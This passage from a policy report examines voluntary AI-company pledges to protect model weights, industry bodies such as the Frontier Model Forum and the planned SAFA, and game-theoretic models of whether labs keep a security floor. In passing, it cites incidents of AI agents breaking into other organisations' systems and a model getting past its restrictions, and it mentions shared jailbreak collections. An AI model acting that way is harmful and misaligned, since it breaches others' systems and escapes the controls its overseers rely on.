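"Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum that all the companies agree to meet, or a separate minimum that each company writes for itself. The word "internal" suggests the second, and the White House didn't say who would write the standards or whether anyone outside the companies would see them. The controls in question are also the Accord's own, so a company could meet every deadline without changing how it protects its weights.

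The Accord's dates still make it easier to enforce through publicity than the 2023 commitments. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company without one has missed its deadline. The 2023 promise to protect model weights could not be checked so simply.

### The Paris appeal of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a remote meeting of governments and companies to support a text on the international security of AI. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews (2026), developers pledged to share information about known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory. The French presidency gave no timetable and described no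 sanctions. The Libnanews report doesn't mention a promise to protect model weights or suggest that the signatories discussed one.

The appeal is still open to new supporters. Governments already differ over how to carry it out. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

| Pledge | Companies | Protection of weights | Dates | Outside check |
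|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Seven, later sixteen | Access by job, insider detection, secure storage | None | Outside experts help test models; none for weight security |
| Seoul, 2024 | Sixteen at first | The same, plus controls tied to each company's own risk thresholds | Safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | The same, plus private details for governments, "as appropriate" |
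| Accord, 2026 | Six | None in the four layers | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor whom each company hires |
| Paris, 2026 | Seven | None reported | None | Independent evaluations, partly public |

A useful security floor would combine a promise to protect model weights with outside checking, and the companies have never combined the two. In 2023 and 2024 they promised to protect weights, with almost no outside checking. They accepted auditors in September 2026 and deadlines that December, but for other risks. Adding weight security to the auditors' work would require only a small edit to the Accord, but it would be a large change for the companies because they would have to let an outsider examine their most sensitive systems.

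### Scoring the 2023 promise

Wang and colleagues tried to establish whether the sixteen signatories had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, keeping the original wording, and looked for public evidence that each company had carried out each one, which required 480 yes-or-no decisions. They read the companies' blog posts, technical papers, policies and product documents, and used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. They counted only information that a company had itself published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports.

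Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76 per cent. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the wording of the commitments left plenty of room for judgement.

The average company scored 53 per cent overall. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues split it into three parts:

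| Part of the promise | Companies with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| Storing and handling weights securely | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Detecting insider threats | Anthropic |
| Limiting access to people who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The study gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in the summary and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which analyses data for governments and companies. Wang and colleagues believed that Palantir didn't develop frontier models, so they gave it full marks by default in the detailed scores. With those three marks, the sixteen companies have 11 out of a possible 48, or 22.9 per cent. If Palantir gets zero, they have 8 out of 48, or 17 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to what companies had documented, since Palantir's marks weren't based on documented security measures.

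Neither average is a good measure of frontier developers, because the sixteen companies include some that mainly use or adapt other people's models. All eight marks that companies earned with evidence went to the first group of seven, whose average works out at 38 per cent. Two companies in that group, Inflection and Meta, scored zero. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, and the promise doesn't cover published weights, so its score is weak evidence of how well it guarded anything else.

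### What a low score means

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. The company may have weak security, or it may have good security and say nothing about it. A lab that described its mediocre protection could outscore a better-protected lab that published nothing. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to show the public what they had done.

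Some scores depended heavily on a company's wording. Anthropic's policy described tools for managing access, but it received no mark for limiting access because the policy didn't say that the limits applied to weights. OpenAI did receive that mark, for describing an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. It scored zero on insider threats because Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a detection programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it also scored zero because it hadn't said that it used such a programme to protect its own AI.

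Companies have some good reason to say little, because a detailed account of who can copy the weights, and how the lab monitors those people, would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that at least one company had documented each of the three parts, and conclude that other companies could say more without revealing anything sensitive. This seems right for general statements, such as that a lab has an insider programme, which would tell a spy very little. A description of what sets off the lab's alarms would be much more useful to a spy.

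The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues couldn't verify companies' published accounts, so a mark shows only that a company described a measure. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned two marks out of three on weight security, among the highest scores. A later press report put both at or just below SL3, which is consistent with those marks because the 2023 promise doesn't require any particular security level.

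Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed a company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent across all the commitments, compared with about 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for frontier safety, also had the six highest scores, but they are among the largest and best-funded companies in the study. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months listing the actions they took for each commitment.

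In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about the commitments, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on testing models and marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and reporting weaknesses. The replies were brief and the companies chose what to include, so asking them directly doesn't settle whether they kept their pledges.

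### Later trackers

Several organisations have continued to compare the companies. The French non-profit SaferAI rates their published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed how labs try to avert catastrophes and was last updated in September 2025. That same month, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a comparison of the reports companies had submitted under a G7 scheme. All three depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

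The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison. Its July 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. Anthropic came first with C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with C and Meta with D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

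None of these grades measures how well a company protects its weights, so three years after the White House commitments, the best-known scorecard in the field still doesn't show whether a company has kept its promise on weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess spending on weight protection because companies rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The closest indicator, "risk treatment", covers companies' plans to contain their models along with several other safeguards.

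The index has other limits as evidence of kept promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree it is safe. None of the companies promised the White House this, and a company could protect its weights well and still reject the call. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which publishes many of its models' weights, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its way of developing AI. This is a fair objection for weight security, since published weights don't need to be kept secret, but it doesn't explain poor grades on testing or governance.

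### Promises that outsiders can check

The clearest evidence of a broken pledge comes from Seoul, where signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit. Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) had not published one when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. The Institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published theirs, so most of the leading American developers kept this part of the pledge. However, the Institute found that their frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

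No comparable test exists for the promise to protect weights. Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders doesn't prove a breach, because the company had promised only a programme to detect insider threats, which can exist without stopping the most skilled insiders. The Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI doesn't settle the matter either, since there is no report that they got near the weights. Even if they had, people could still argue about whether the environment had been "appropriately" secure. OpenAI insiders' claims that managers put speed ahead of security are more worrying, because they describe how decisions were made, but they are too general to show that the company broke its word.

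The large developers have probably kept the letter of the 2023 promise, mainly because it is so hard to break. A company could quietly weaken its security and still comply, as long as it kept an insider-threat programme and a server with restricted access. Five of the developers had published evidence of meeting at least part of the promise by the end of 2024, and nobody has shown that any of them lacks basic access controls. It is unknown whether they would have had those controls without the promise.

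## Which industry bodies could write and police a common standard?

No industry body sets a minimum level of protection for model weights or checks whether developers meet one. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety organisation, publishes security advice but does not require its members to follow it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second body, SAFA, to write common rules and accredit auditors, but reports of the plan do not list weight security among its tasks.

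### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director prepared for a congressional subcommittee that June, lists the four founders, Amazon and Meta as the Forum's six members. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Accord three months later, were not members, and neither was any Chinese developer.

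The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund it, and representatives of the member companies sit on the operating board that oversees its director, Meserole. It does not lobby. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* records that in 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds, but the later description of the Forum's governance mentions only the director and the operating board. If the Forum began inspecting its members, its staff would be judging the companies that supervise them and pay their salaries.

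The Frontier Model Forum's published conditions for joining are fairly light. According to a 2024 copy of its *Membership* page, companies must provide evidence that they can build or deploy frontier models, that they support safety research, and that their safety reviews may lead them to delay or suspend a model's release. They must also fund the Forum for at least three years. The page mentions no security level, audit or grounds for expulsion. The Forum may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders cannot hold members to them without seeing them.

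Meserole's list of members in June 2026 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, although all four had by then retreated from their pledges to pause. They had not clearly broken the membership conditions, which require only a review process that "may" lead to a delay. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a company has kept its earlier promises.

The Forum's membership definition of "frontier" would be useful for a security floor. It covers any model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company a few months behind the leader would therefore still count, whereas the 2023 White House commitments might not cover it.

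### What the Forum recommends for weights

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is the closest thing it has published to a common standard for weights. It recommends that companies:

- encrypt stored weights, and encrypt data when it moves between systems;
- give people and programs only the access they need;
- require two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks;
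- record what staff do, look for unusual behaviour and train employees to notice insider threats;
- prepare for break-ins and rehearse the response.

The Forum's advice is sensible, and much of it overlaps with RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3, but it includes almost no numbers. RAND gives numbers for many of its measures, such as a limit of 20 people who may copy the weights at SL3.

The Forum's encryption advice also has a gap, because it covers only storage and transfer. Encrypting a stored file protects it from someone who steals the disk without the key, but does much less against a researcher whose account is allowed to decrypt the file, or an intruder who has taken over that account. RAND's SL4 addresses this by keeping weights encrypted even while a chip is using them.

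The Forum calls its recommendations a starting point that "may not apply to all firms in all situations". It drew them from its members' published information and from conversations with their security experts, to document approaches the members already agreed on. A new developer could learn a good deal from them, but they would require no change from members that already work this way and carry no penalty for members that don't.

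The Forum also says that independent audits can help companies show that they follow good practice, "even when not required". It recommends basing minimum security baselines on existing standards, such as a widely used list of general cybersecurity controls. But each company sets its own baseline and decides whether to hire an auditor, so two members could follow this advice and still end up with different minimums.

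### How members warn one another

The Forum's other main contribution to security is a system for sharing warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in AI models, threats of unauthorised access to them, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The second category is the most relevant to weight theft. For example, if hackers sent OpenAI engineers fake job offers carrying malicious software, OpenAI could pass on the details, and Anthropic could block the same messages before its staff opened them.

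Sharing information about threats helps developers keep up with attackers, who change their methods faster than committees can revise a floor. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and improved safety methods. The Forum said its system kept these exchanges confidential and within competition law, and that it planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. It gave no figures for how often members shared information, so it is hard to tell how much protection the system provides.

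Members also learn more about attackers than about each other under the agreement. A lab can warn its rivals about a hacking group without revealing that its own researchers can still read the weights directly. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how the Forum enforces it, if it does at all. Nor do they know what happens when a member keeps quiet about a serious break-in. Companies may also choose what to tell officials. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary government briefings that may be informal and depend on mutual agreement about what is useful to share.

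Other Forum work concerns misuse. Members have used the sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In 2026 the Forum also produced a report on managing cyber risks and, in November, a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. A shared way to rate jailbreaks would help companies compare how easily people can get around their models' safeguards, but not how easily someone could copy the weights.

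### Could the Forum become an enforcer?

The Forum describes itself as a place where companies pool expertise, not as a regulator. In 2023 its founders called it "one vehicle" for discussion and action across organisations. Meserole told Congress that it had set up its warning system, allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and testing, and pioneered "practices and standards". This work may well be useful, but he did not claim that the Forum had inspected a member or required one to meet a standard.

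When Frontier Model Forum staff introduced a series of reports on safety frameworks, they acknowledged "significant variation" in how companies carry them out. They argued that a more uniform approach would set clear expectations and let people compare companies' assurances. That is a good argument for a common floor, but the reports aim to inform companies and support the development of standards, so members still decide whether to adopt one.

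Unlike a new body, the Forum already brings together security staff from six competitors and has legal arrangements for confidential exchanges. Meserole advised Congress to build on existing information channels because that would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". His advice was about sharing information, not enforcement, but a new enforcement body would also have to earn the companies' trust before they let it examine their systems.

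To police a floor, the Forum would need a written minimum, the right to send in inspectors and a penalty for members that fail. Its operating board could presumably propose all three, but the board represents the companies that would be inspected, and any of them might prefer to leave. The Forum has only six members, so losing one or two would noticeably reduce its budget and the share of frontier models its rules could cover.

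### The plan for SAFA

The idea for SAFA grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026. He wanted a new American organisation to test the strongest models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing requires expensive computers and highly skilled staff. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

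The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

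On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator has since said that SAFA has launched, but the better-sourced reports give only the target date, so it is safer to treat SAFA as a plan. OpenAI has confirmed the talks on the record, but the name, the launch date and most of the details come from The Information's unnamed sources.

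At the time of that report, the working group was still choosing leaders. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Other possible leaders included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. 李 noted that the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

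The companies haven't said how SAFA would enforce its rules. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry. SAFA would have no legal power to stop a company from training or selling a model, so its strongest penalty would probably be to publicly withdraw its approval. That might still hurt a company if large customers or insurers came to expect SAFA's approval.

### Would SAFA cover model weights?

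The reports describe four main tasks, all concerning safety in a broad sense. None is explicitly about protecting model weights, although a standard for weights could fit into most of them.

| Planned task | What SAFA would do | Possible use for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Support outside groups that test models | Little, because the tests examine the model and not the servers that hold it |
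| Incident reports | Set common rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Companies might have to report a theft or attempted theft |
| Earlier voluntary promises | Spell out how labs should carry them out | Could turn the 2023 promise on weights into a list of measures |
| Outside auditors | Decide who is qualified to audit AI companies | Could approve auditors able to inspect a lab's defences |

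The third task looks the most promising. SAFA could define the "appropriately secure environment" that the three companies promised in 2023 as, for example, RAND's 2024 measures for SL3. It could then accredit auditors to check those measures, so that outsiders could show when a company fell below the floor. The reports contain no sign that the three companies have agreed to this. They might focus instead on testing promises, which are easier to discuss in public and closer to the incidents that made SAFA seem urgent.

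Those incidents involved AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. The Turkish newspaper article *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, in Dünya, gives examples of what the reporting rules might cover: a model unexpectedly reaching another system, getting past its restrictions or showing a dangerous ability. Theft of a model's weights isn't among the examples. It would be odd for SAFA to leave it out of the final rules, but the companies would have to decide whether to report only confirmed thefts or also suspicious access, which is more common and more embarrassing.

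SAFA's plans for outside testing could also create a new security problem. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Such evaluators could help hold the company to its promises, but each would be another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten. According to Dünya, SAFA may set security criteria for the testing organisations. These criteria would matter almost as much as the tests to a lab that wants to protect its weights.

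### Who would take the tests, and who would run them?

The working group hasn't settled how companies would join or which models SAFA would cover. It expects to leave Meta and many makers of open-weight models out of the first round of evaluations, according to 李, although they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. SAFA would set that capability threshold. A lower threshold would bring in more of the companies that could undercut the founders, but it would also make the body harder to launch because more companies would object.

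The group is also debating whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, already does some of it. Some members of the working group doubt that the Center has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want to add more tests alongside its own. They have not decided how the two would divide the work.

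To inspect weight security, SAFA would need people with different skills, because someone who can test whether a model helps design a virus may not know how to break into a data centre. None of the reports says whether SAFA would arrange the staged attacks that RAND recommends.

### Who objects

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. This approach has some appeal when a faulty product mainly harms its buyers, who can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. It works much less well for stolen weights, because the people harmed by a thief's copy may never have been customers of the company that lost it and may be unable to find out which company that was.

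Meta has accepted some forms of cooperation. It was a member of the Forum in June 2026, and in September Zuckerberg signed the Accord, which promises joint work on standards. He may accept shared advice and oppose only a body with authority over Meta. If so, he would probably object to an audited floor even if he found its security measures acceptable.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attacked the reasons for the new standards on 14 September, calling recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and saying that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". 李 attributes the stalling of the White House order partly to public opposition from Huang and Zuckerberg. Huang's argument only slightly weakens the case for protecting weights, because that case also rests on ordinary theft and espionage.

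Nvidia also belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched in July 2026 and had more than 120 member organisations by early August, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia helped lead the drafting of the alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would report security incidents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would warn those affected and point out recurring failures. If members chose to report their own weaknesses, SAFE would reveal more about those weaknesses than the Forum's sharing agreement does. But as described so far, SAFE includes no minimum security standard that members must meet.

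Huang has cited the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to argue that open models belong in any such system. Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* reports that he said closed AI had "blocked essential forensics" during the incident and that an open-weight model had helped. A body run only by companies that sell access to closed models might overlook cases like this.

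Other critics worry that the largest companies would write rules to suit themselves. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said everyone agreed on the need for guardrails but disagreed over "who writes them". Consistent with this, Cohere joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral in November in supporting the Paris appeal, whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed.

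The complaint is partly justified for weight security. OpenAI or Google could afford the security team of about 100 that SL4 requires, but a developer with 300 employees would need a third of its staff for it. Companies that publish their weights would have no reason to follow such a rule for those models, so the burden would fall mainly on smaller developers that keep theirs private. A floor could avoid much of this burden by applying only to models whose theft would be especially dangerous. The smaller developers would then have to trust SAFA's threshold, which three of their largest competitors would have helped to write.

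Stan reported that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, instead argued for independent standard-setting and auditing and opposed a regulator under White House control. SAFA would be independent of the White House, but its independence from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on who funds it, who appoints its leaders and whether it can publish a finding that one of them has failed. The companies have not yet answered those questions publicly. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public worry, and doubted that bodies like SAFA would necessarily solve the underlying problem.

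## Is a security pledge a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

No industry body can yet punish a lab for falling below a security floor, so a voluntary floor lasts only as long as each lab prefers to meet it. That preference depends partly on what the lab expects its rivals to do. Game theory offers two standard models that might fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does best by skipping the floor even if it is certain that its rival will meet it. In an assurance game, a lab wants to meet the floor if it is confident enough that its rival will too. This game is also called a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either could catch a hare alone.

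Anthropic's phrase "collective action problem" fits both games. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines such a problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it is better off defecting, given what it expects the others to do. This deliberately loosens an older definition, in which each party is better off defecting whatever the others do. Under the looser definition, a lab may be defecting only because it distrusts its rivals.

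### A choice between two labs

Suppose two labs each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to meet a security floor. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 0, and all other payoffs are measured relative to that.

- Meeting the floor costs a lab c. This is the money and delay, less whatever the lab saves because its own model is harder to steal.
- If both labs meet the floor, each gains B from a safer industry.
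- A lab that meets the floor alone also loses d, because its rival pulls ahead.
- A lab that skips the floor alone gains g.

| | Rival meets the floor | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab meets the floor | B − c | −(c + d) |
| Lab skips it | g | 0 |

If the rival skips, the lab loses c + d by meeting the floor and nothing by skipping, so it skips. If the rival meets the floor, the lab gets B − c by meeting it too and g by skipping. When g is larger than B − c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab skips whatever its rival does, so both get 0 when each could have had B − c.

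When B − c is larger than g, each lab wants to match the other, and the labs are in an assurance game. Both meeting the floor and both skipping it are stable outcomes, because neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Two labs that would both prefer a floor can therefore fail to establish one.

In an assurance game, a lab has to judge how likely its rival is to comply. Call that probability p. Meeting the floor gives the lab p(B − c) − (1 − p)(c + d) on average, and skipping it gives pg. Meeting it is at least as good when

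p ≥ (c + d) / (B + d − g).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B = 10, c = 3 and d = 2. If both labs meet the floor, each gets 7, and a lab that meets it alone loses 5. If skipping alone gains 4, a lab should meet the floor when it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is at least 0.625. At exactly that probability, both choices are worth 2.5. If skipping alone gains 8, the required probability is 1.25, which is impossible. Even a lab certain that its rival will comply does better by skipping, because it gets 8 instead of 7.

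Some labs may be in neither game. If protecting its own model is worth more to a lab than the money and competitive ground it gives up by meeting the floor, c + d is negative and the lab will meet the floor even when its rival doesn't. If the floor costs more than the shared gain is worth, so that B is smaller than c, both labs are better off without it and have no reason to agree to it.

A lab's view of the danger can decide which of these cases applies. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Both players therefore earn more per round if both are unsafe, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect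 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both would be better off playing safely, although unsafe play still earns a player more in any single round.

### More than one rival

Six companies signed the Accord, so each has five rivals. Suppose the shared gain appears only if all six meet a floor, and each rival decides independently. A lab still needs a 62.5 per cent chance that everyone else complies, which requires about a 91 per cent chance for each rival, since 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.625. If the lab puts each rival's chance at 90 per cent, the chance that all five comply is only 59 per cent, so it should skip the floor.

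The assumption that the rivals act independently makes this figure high. If the five rivals watched one another so closely that they all did the same thing, 0.625 would be enough. A lab can also remove some doubt by showing that it complies. If three of the five rivals had proved that they met the floor, the sixth lab would need only 0.79 confidence in each of the other two.

### What makes cooperation easier

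Askell and colleagues argue that customers, courts and regulators give most companies a reason to make safe products, but that these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Competition also discourages safety spending, because if one company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish further behind, which gives them a reason to cut their own spending.

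They identify five factors that help companies cooperate. One is trust, which is p in the two-lab game. The other four correspond to the payoffs, so the table below changes one payoff at a time by 2 to show how much each of them matters.

| Factor | Change in the game | Trust needed when g starts at 4 | Trust needed when g starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.625 | No level is enough |
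| More to gain from cooperating | B rises to 12 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Less to lose by cooperating alone | d falls to 0 | 0.50 | No level is enough |
| Less to gain by defecting alone | g falls by 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| More to lose if both defect | Both skipping gives −2 | 0.50 | No level is enough |

All four changes help equally in the assurance game, but two of them achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Reducing a lab's loss from complying alone doesn't help, because the lab would skip the security measures even if its rival fully complied. Warnings about what will happen if every lab neglects security don't help either, unless the damage would also reach a lab that skips alone.

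The two games therefore need different remedies. Labs in an assurance game need trust and a way to see what rivals are doing, so a pledge backed by good evidence could be enough. Labs in a dilemma need a penalty or a long relationship in which cheating hurts them later. With g = 8, a penalty slightly above 1 for a lab that skips while its rival complies would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty above 5 for any lab that skips would make complying the best choice whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, these penalties would have to exceed 4 and 20 to have the same effect.

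Askell and colleagues recommend a mixture of these remedies, in which companies correct mistaken beliefs about how far their interests conflict, work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to oversight and create stronger incentives to follow safety standards. They concede that their analysis assumes being first is a substantial advantage, although companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes. If being first matters less than AI companies believe, then g and d are smaller, and a floor is easier to sustain. They also concede that they treat cooperation as a deliberate yes-or-no choice. In practice, a lab might fall below a security floor because nobody noticed an old server.

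### Who benefits when one lab skips

The answer depends largely on where the shared gain comes from. If a lab gains only because its rival's model is harder to steal, it gets that benefit whether or not it protects its own model. A lab that is alone in skipping security then gets all of B plus a lead in the race, so g must be larger than B − c and the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A security pledge is an assurance game only if a lab that skips the pledged security loses part of the shared gain itself. This could happen if a foreign intelligence service wants a frontier model and doesn't mind whose. Stealing from one badly protected lab would be enough, and both labs would then face a new competitor or a more dangerous attacker. It could also happen if governments would leave the industry alone only while every leading lab kept its word. If one lab broke its pledge, every lab would lose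 the shared gain, including the one that broke it.

Contagion also links the labs' incentives. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied airlines deciding whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that screens can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. This happened in 1988, when a bomb loaded in Malta destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland.

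In their worked example, an airline without screening has a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags. It has a further 10 per cent chance of receiving a bomb from an unscreened partner. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, so it is worthwhile. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, less than it costs, because in one case in ten a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore wants to do what the other does. By the same arithmetic as in the two-lab game, an airline should screen if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that the other will.

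The price of the equipment determines which game the airlines are in:

- Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does.
- Between 180 and 200, they are in an assurance game.
- Between 200 and 280, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 280, both are better off without screening.

In the airline example, the range of costs that produces a dilemma is four times as wide as the range that produces an assurance game. The dilemma range would also be wider for labs if contagion between them were weak. Suppose an unprotected lab has a 10 per cent chance each year of a theft that would cost it $1 billion, and a further 5 per cent chance of the same loss because its rival is unprotected. Under the airline formula, the labs are in an assurance game only if full protection costs between $95 million and $100 million a year. They are in a dilemma if it costs between $100 million and $145 million.

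Kunreuther and Heal found that contagion is stronger among computers on a shared network, because a hacker who gets into one can often reach the rest. With the same probabilities, each of ten airlines would screen regardless of what the others did if screening cost less than about 181. The figure falls to about 77 for ten networked computers. Labs run separate systems, so they resemble the airlines more than the network, although a flaw at a shared supplier or an attack using a stolen model could spread from one lab to another.

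### When a rival's protection weakens the incentive

In the airline case, one company's investment makes investing more attractive to the others. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a later and more general treatment, shows that one party's investment can also have the opposite effect. One of its cases is a vaccine that protects a person completely. The more of a person's neighbours are vaccinated, the less likely that person is to catch the disease, and the less reason they have to get the vaccine. Another is research, where a company that can learn from a rival's discovery without paying for it has a reason to wait.

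Some security work resembles research in this respect. A lab that pays a chipmaker to develop the special hardware SL5 needs may see its rivals buy the same chip a year later, so each lab might prefer that another go first. A promise by all labs to share the cost would help, but evidence that a rival had already paid would make the problem worse.

A visible defence can push an attacker towards the neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar choosing at random among identical houses. If one of ten houses has a sign advertising an alarm, the chance of being the target rises from one in ten to one in nine for each of the others. Their owners then have more reason to install alarms. If spies would be satisfied with any frontier model, a lab that openly improves its security could likewise make weaker rivals more likely targets and give them more reason to improve theirs.

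A hidden defence has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed device that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it also protects cars without it, and buyers receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. Labs usually keep the details of their security secret, for good reason. But if spies can't tell which labs are well protected, labs that spend little on security also benefit from the deterrence that others paid for.

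Where investments reinforce one another, a few companies can sometimes bring in everyone else. Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group that can do this the "minimum critical coalition" and prove that it is also the cheapest group to persuade. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies planning SAFA, could be such a group for weight security, but only if the remaining labs are in an assurance game. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would stay out even if all three complied, because staying out would give it a lead over them.

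### Repeated dealings

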